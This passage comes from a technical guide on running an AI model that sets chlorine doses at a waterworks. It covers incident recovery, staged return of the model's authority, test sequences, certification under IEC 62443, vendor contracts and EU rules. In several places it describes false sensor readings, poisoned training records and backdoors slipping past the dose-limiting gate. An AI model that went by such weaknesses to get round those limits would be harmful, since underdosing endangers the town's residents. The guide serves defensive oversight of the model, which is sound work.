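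2. Preserve the records. Before anyone reboots or repairs anything, staff copy the server's memory and disk, the model package, the broker's messages, the dose records and the analysers' settings to storage that no plant account can alter.
3. Verify the sensors by independent measurement.
4. Restore a known model. Staff rebuild the server from clean installation files, issue new keys and load an approved package.
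5. Run the model without write access, while the table still sets the dose.
6. Return authority in stages.

Restoring the dose doesn't treat water that has already left the works. As soon as the fallback is running, the water quality manager should order samples from the tank and the town and decide whether to warn residents.

One hand sample isn't enough for the third step. If an attacker has frozen both analysers at 0.8 mg/L, their readings will match a sample from water that contains 0.8. Staff should take a sample from a different tap, raise the dose by 0.2 mg/L, wait for the water to reach the analysers and take another sample. If the analysers are working, their readings should also rise by 0.2. Staff also need to check the flow and turbidity meters independently, because the model uses both.

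In the fourth step, the newest backup may be the wrong one to restore, because staff need a package from before the earliest sign of tampering. They should check its signatures on another machine. If someone altered the training records, staff may have to go back several versions. Engineers should also mark the false readings in the historian, or the next training run will use them as real data.

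In the fifth step, engineers can work out what each unused dose would have done:

chlorine left by the model's dose = model's dose − (applied dose − measured chlorine)

If the table's dose of 1.6 mg/L left 0.8 mg/L, the water used up 0.8 mg/L. A proposal of 1.5 mg/L for the same water would have left 0.7 mg/L, which is acceptable. Two weeks of this would give 4,032 proposals to check. But the model's corrections have no effect on the water during this step, so the step doesn't test whether they would overshoot, which is one reason to restore authority gradually.

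| Stage | What the model may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| No write access | Calculate doses that the station doesn't use | Two weeks of acceptable doses, including one storm |
| Advice | Suggest doses for an operator to enter | One week in which staff can explain every rejected dose |
| Narrow limits | Write doses from 1.45 to 1.825 mg/L | Two weeks without an unexplained alarm |
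| Full authority | Write doses from 1.0 to 2.5 mg/L | Approval by the process engineer and the water quality manager |

John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, objects in The IT Nerd's article that advice on securing OT often ignores old equipment. He argues that some systems can't be isolated from the rest of the network without serious operational problems. An AI supervisor should be easier to isolate, because the owner can plan for it before installation. But if a waterworks scraps its old dosing controls once the supervisor works well, isolating the supervisor, which is the first step of recovery, will be as hard as Strand describes.

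If investigators never find out how the readings became false, the owner could keep the model within the narrow limits until the station has another independent chlorine sensor. Dosing would be less efficient in the meantime.

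## Testing, updating and certifying the model

A signed model package is only as reliable as the tests done before it was signed. The vendor's certificates cover some of those tests, but they don't show that the model doses correctly at this station. The waterworks therefore has to run its own tests and decide how many to repeat each time the vendor retrains the model. The station's numbers are again illustrative.

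### What Part 4-1 asks of a supplier

IEC 62443-4-1, *Secure product development lifecycle requirements* (IEC, 2018), divides the supplier's work into eight practices. These suit ordinary software well, but the buyer of a learned model has a further question to ask under each.

| Practice | What it covers | What to ask about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Security management | Responsibilities, protected development computers, signing keys, outside components | Where did the training data come from, and who could alter it? |
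| Security requirements | The product's intended surroundings and a threat model | Does the threat model include false readings? |
| Secure by design | Layered defences and design reviews | What limits the dose if the model is wrong? |
| Secure implementation | Code reviews and coding standards | What replaces a review, since nobody can read the weights line by line? |
| Verification and validation testing | Tests against the security requirements | Did the testers falsify any inputs? |
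| Management of security issues | Receiving, assessing and fixing reported flaws | Does repeated underdosing count as a flaw? |
| Security update management | Testing, documenting and delivering updates | Does a retrained model count as an update? |
| Security guidelines | Instructions for safe use | In what kinds of water did the vendor test the model? |

These requirements apply to the product's developer and maintainer, not to the plant that uses it. If the station's own engineers retrain the model, they arguably become its maintainer, and the vendor's certificate doesn't cover their work.

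### What a component certificate covers

A product can pass testing for CR 3.5, the component requirement on input validation in Part 4-2, without being tested against false readings. In the assessment of CIP's open-source platform, testers fuzzed four basic network protocols, which means they sent malformed data to see whether the platform would fail. It passed. A reading of 1.4 mg/L from water that contains 0.8 is well formed, so a test like this can't show how a dosing model would respond to it. The same assessment marks CR 3.6, on deterministic output, as not applicable to a platform, and whoever builds dosing software on top would have to meet it.

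ISASecure, a certification scheme for the 62443 standards, assesses components in four categories: the supplier's development process, the records that process produced for the product, the product's security functions, and its known vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *IEC 62443-4-2, the need to secure components* explains that the laboratory scans the component for these vulnerabilities. None of the four categories covers whether a model chooses the right dose.

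A certificate applies to a particular version. ISASecure's *ISA/IEC 62443-4-2 Certified Components* lists one for each entry, such as version 7.0 of an ABB controller, certified at level 1 in November 2025. If a vendor had a dosing model certified and then retrained it every quarter, the version in use would soon differ from the one on the certificate. Certificates for whole sites have a similar problem, because ISASecure grants them for three years, with periodic reviews, and the model would go through 12 versions in that time.

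The supplier's threat model and its documented security context, meaning the surroundings the supplier assumes, may be more useful than the certificate. The evaluation method for Part 4-2, which IEC (2025) published as Part 6-2, requires both. If the threat model doesn't mention false readings, the laboratory probably didn't test for them. The buyer should also ask how the laboratory tested, because the method doesn't specify particular tools, according to Singapore Standards eShop's *TR IEC/TS 62443-6-2:2026* (2026).

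### Whether retraining is a patch

Staff usually classify a change as a patch, a configuration change or a new component, and the class determines how much they retest. A retrained model looks like a patch because its file arrives through the update channel and the program that runs it stays the same.

It isn't clear from the standards' wording that a retrained model counts as a security update. A draft European amendment to Part 4-1, CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-1:2018/prAA:2026* (2026), defines security update management as acquiring, testing and installing "software security updates (code changes)". Retraining changes a model's weights but not its code. A supplier could therefore argue that its duties to test updates and deliver them promptly don't apply to a retrained model, even one retrained to remove a backdoor. To prevent this, the owner should have the contract define a retrained model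 as an update.

Retraining also affects more of the product than a patch does. Belliardi (2026), in *Extract from Standards Landscape, Ongoing Activities & Strategy*, says that engineers may be unable to patch a single component of a learned system and may have to retrain the model on new data. Belliardi is secretary of the IEC committee for industrial automation but was giving a personal opinion. A programmer can usually fix one function without changing the others, but retraining adjusts weights that can affect every dose, so a release meant to improve dosing after storms may also change it on cold, clear days.

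Staff can check for this by running the old and new versions on the past year's 105,120 sets of readings. Suppose their doses differ by more than 0.1 mg/L in 2,100 sets, 1,900 of them from the hours after storms. The release then mostly did what the vendor intended, but somebody still has to explain the other 200 differences before the engineer and the manager sign the package.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, has a procedure for handling changes to certified products that the waterworks could adopt. According to ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, whoever requested the original evaluation analyses how a change affects the security functions that the evaluators examined, and classifies the impact as major or minor. If it seems minor, they can ask the certification body to confirm this. The station could sensibly classify all retraining as major.

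| Change | Treat it as | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| A fix to the server's operating system | Patch | Whether the same readings still give the same doses, and what happens if the server fails |
| A new chlorine target of 0.9 mg/L | Configuration change | Everything from the simulation onwards |
| New weights with the same inputs | New component | The full test sequence |
| A new input, such as acidity | New component in a new design | The full test sequence, after a new risk assessment and new conduit rules |

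The patch requires a check of the doses because an update can replace a math library the model uses, which may slightly change its results.

### A test sequence for the station

CISA and its partners advise owners to begin on test infrastructure, where rough tests allow quick changes, and then move to more realistic equipment, including real hardware, before testing in production. At the station, this gives five stages, each with the same three failures. In every stage, the fallback is the table that sets the dose at 1.6 mg/L in clear water and 2.2 mg/L in cloudy water.

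| Stage | False readings | Loss of the model | Forced fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Add 0.6 mg/L to both analysers' records. *Pass:* the gate removes all authority in the first cycle | Delete the model's doses during a storm. *Pass:* the software selects the table within 16 minutes | Make one analyser fluctuate in every recorded storm. *Pass:* the table's dose would have left at least 0.5 mg/L |
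| Simulation | Add errors of 0.05 to 0.6 mg/L, suddenly and gradually. *Pass:* at least 0.5 mg/L always remains | Stop the model during a storm. *Pass:* at least 0.5 mg/L remains | Trigger the gate ten times in a day. *Pass:* the dose doesn't swing back and forth |
| Real controller, simulated water | Put false electrical signals on the controller's terminals. *Pass:* the same as in simulation | Unplug the server and leave its last dose in the broker. *Pass:* the pump keeps running and the table takes over within 16 minutes | Remove all authority at 2.5 mg/L in clear water. *Pass:* the dose reaches 1.6 in three steps |
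| No write access | Give both analysers a test solution containing 1.4 mg/L. *Pass:* the gate calculates zero authority | Switch the server off for a day. *Pass:* an alarm sounds within 16 minutes and the dose is unaffected | Dose by hand for one shift. *Pass:* hand samples stay between 0.6 and 1.0 mg/L |
| Limited authority | Repeat the test solution on a clear day. *Pass:* the dose returns to 1.6 mg/L in the next cycle | Switch the server off without warning the operators. *Pass:* they follow the written procedure | Take control from the model and give it back. *Pass:* full authority within the narrow limits takes at least 100 minutes to return |

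The 16 minutes allow for the collector's 15-minute age limit and its ten-second checks.

#### Why recorded data isn't enough

The first stage uses recorded water data, which doesn't change in response to the model's doses, so it can test only one dose at a time. It therefore can't show the effect of the 30-minute delay before water reaches the analysers.

Suppose the station doses 1.6 mg/L when the water needs 1.8, so that 0.6 mg/L remains instead of 0.8. A model that raises the dose by half the shortfall every five minutes would add 0.1 mg/L. That looks sensible on recorded data. In a simulation, the analysers keep reading 0.6 for half an hour, and the model adds 0.1 six times. The dose reaches 2.2 mg/L and leaves 1.2 in the water, further from the 0.8 target than before.

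The delay can also undermine the gate. The earlier worst case, in which 0.58 mg/L remained, assumed that the model stops cutting the dose once the displayed chlorine returns to 0.8 mg/L. If both analysers read only 0.1 mg/L too high, the gate leaves the model with full authority. With the delay, this model would cut the dose by 0.05 mg/L six times, leave 0.5 mg/L in the water, and keep cutting. It would fail the simulation, and the engineers would have to tighten the gate or make the model wait for the effect of each change.

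#### Real controllers and real water

The third stage uses a spare controller running the station's own program, along with the real broker, collector and gate. A computer simulates the water, generates the analysers' signals and reads the command to the pump. This stage can reveal faults that don't appear in a pure simulation, such as a wrong unit or a late message. CISA and its partners say that virtual controllers can speed up testing when the physical effects don't need modelling.

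In the fourth stage, the table sets the real dose without using the analysers, so staff can put test solution through them without affecting the town. This tests the whole path from sensor to gate, while editing a number in software tests only part of it.

Two weeks without a bad dose is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each dose independently has a probability *p* of being bad, then:

chance of 4,032 good doses in a row = (1 − *p*)⁴⁰³²

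This chance falls below 5 percent only if *p* is more than about 0.00074. Two weeks without a bad dose therefore can't rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a model that writes 78 bad doses a year. Successive doses also resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker still. Adding storms to the test would provide more evidence than adding quiet days.

The limits protect the town in the last stage. The model can't dose below 1.45 mg/L, so if the gate fails during the test on a day when the water uses up 0.8 mg/L, at least 0.65 mg/L remains. Staff still take hand samples from another tap, because the analysers aren't measuring the town's water during the test.

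*Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?* (Thermos, 2026) recommends a similar progression, in which owners transfer authority to the AI in stages and require different evidence for advice, supervisory influence and autonomous action. Thermos writes for a company that tests such systems, so he has an interest in recommending more testing. But the station's overshooting model supports his recommendation, because it would have passed a single test on recorded data.

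### What to demand from vendors

The joint guidance tells owners to require in the contract that the vendor describe every AI feature in the product, explain where its models run and provide a software bill of materials (a list of the product's software components). The owner should compile an inventory of AI components across the plant and the equipment that depends on them. Owners can't do this without the vendors' help, because an analyser with a built-in model may look the same as one without.

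A bill of materials might contain little information about the model itself. CISA and its partners say the minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software. CENELEC's draft definition suggests details such as name, version, origin, licence and known vulnerabilities. The waterworks should also ask for the source and dates of the training data.

The other demands are easier to turn into tests:

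- **Data use.** The contract should state whether the vendor may train on the plant's data, where the data are stored and how they travel. A model can retain patterns from readings that the plant would otherwise have deleted.
- **Operation without the vendor's cloud.** Before paying, staff could disconnect the product from the internet for a week and compare its doses with the previous week's.
- **Disabling AI features.** The operator should control the switch. Staff should check that an analyser still measures chlorine with its AI turned off.
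- **Warnings.** The vendor should tell its customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, as well as reporting ordinary security flaws.

The last demand matters most to a small waterworks. If a vendor's model runs in 40 towns and underdoses after a storm in one of them, operators in the other 39 need to know before their next storm, even if no attacker was involved.

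### NIST's control overlays for AI

NIST is writing overlays that adapt its SP 800-53 catalogue to AI, separately from its revision of SP 800-82. On 20 October it renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), after an executive order of 29 September required federal departments and agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". NIST did not change its earlier documents, so searches need both terms. The new abbreviation is also confusing because SP 800-53 already uses SI for its integrity controls, such as SI-10.

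The project covers five uses: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. Only the overlay for predictive models has an outline, which NIST (2026) released for a workshop in January. NIST intended to publish a full draft by the end of June, but the project page, updated in October, lists only the outline and a concept paper from 2025. NIST planned to finish the whole series in 2027.

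The outline's proposed controls include impact analysis before a change, separate test environments and restricting inputs to trusted sources. These would support the station's test sequence, but the outline's examples are a model that predicts equipment failures and one that screens job applicants, neither of which writes setpoints. The outline also assumes a moderate-impact system, while the dosing station would presumably be high impact. An owner could use the outline as a checklist now, but there is no finished overlay to comply with.

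### Whether existing standards are enough

ISA's November 2025 position paper, *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, argues that ISA's existing standards are a sound base for AI and describes the 62443 series as a flexible and comprehensive framework for addressing current and future vulnerabilities. Thermos argues that once a model influences operations, its data pipelines, model stores and update channels belong in the plant's zones and conduits like any other equipment, and that this is practical because owners already know how to secure zones and conduits.

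CISA and its partners say that international technical standards for AI are broadly aimed at IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. They still refer owners to three documents on securing AI from ETSI, a European standards body, and advise them to check how far AI standards apply to OT.

ISA and the agencies can both be right, because ISA is discussing industrial standards that barely cover AI, while the agencies are discussing AI standards with little guidance for industry. ISA also concedes in its paper that AI has "no well-established assurance regime" and calls for new standards. The station's owner can use IEC 62443 to decide where to put the model and who may change it, but has to write the pass criteria for the model's doses.

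Some of the missing standards are in progress. Belliardi's list from May includes second editions of Parts 3-3, 4-1 and 4-2, a three-part standard on AI and functional safety (ISO/IEC 22440) and a series on industrial agents (IEC 63718). An IEC group is also studying AI in industrial automation. Belliardi thinks security standards for manufacturing systems that rely heavily on AI are more urgent than the functional safety work and further behind. Until those standards are published, he says, AI in manufacturing has to meet the current ones.

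### European duties

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, so it mainly affects the companies that sell the model and the controller. Vulnerability reporting began on 11 September 2026 and enforcement starts on 11 December 2027, according to *The CRA Timeline* (2026), a chart from the certification company exida.

CENELEC is amending Parts 4-1 and 4-2 to match the law. If the EU cites the finished amendments in its Official Journal, products that follow them will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Comments on both drafts closed in June. CEN-CENELEC (2025) had numbered the Part 4-2 amendment as a 2026 document, but a standards catalogue now gives August 2027 for both amendments, about four months before enforcement begins. The Part 4-2 draft adds acceptance criteria and a full evaluation method, which should make certificates easier to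 compare. None of the main changes listed in the two drafts is specific to learned models.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the model itself. It classes AI as high-risk if it is intended to be a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Safety components include those whose failure endangers people's health. The owner should get legal advice before accepting a vendor's argument that the trip is the safety component and the model only optimises the dose, because the trip can't correct an underdose. High-risk systems need risk management, logging, human oversight and protection against attack. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, so the owner should confirm the date in force before signing a contract.
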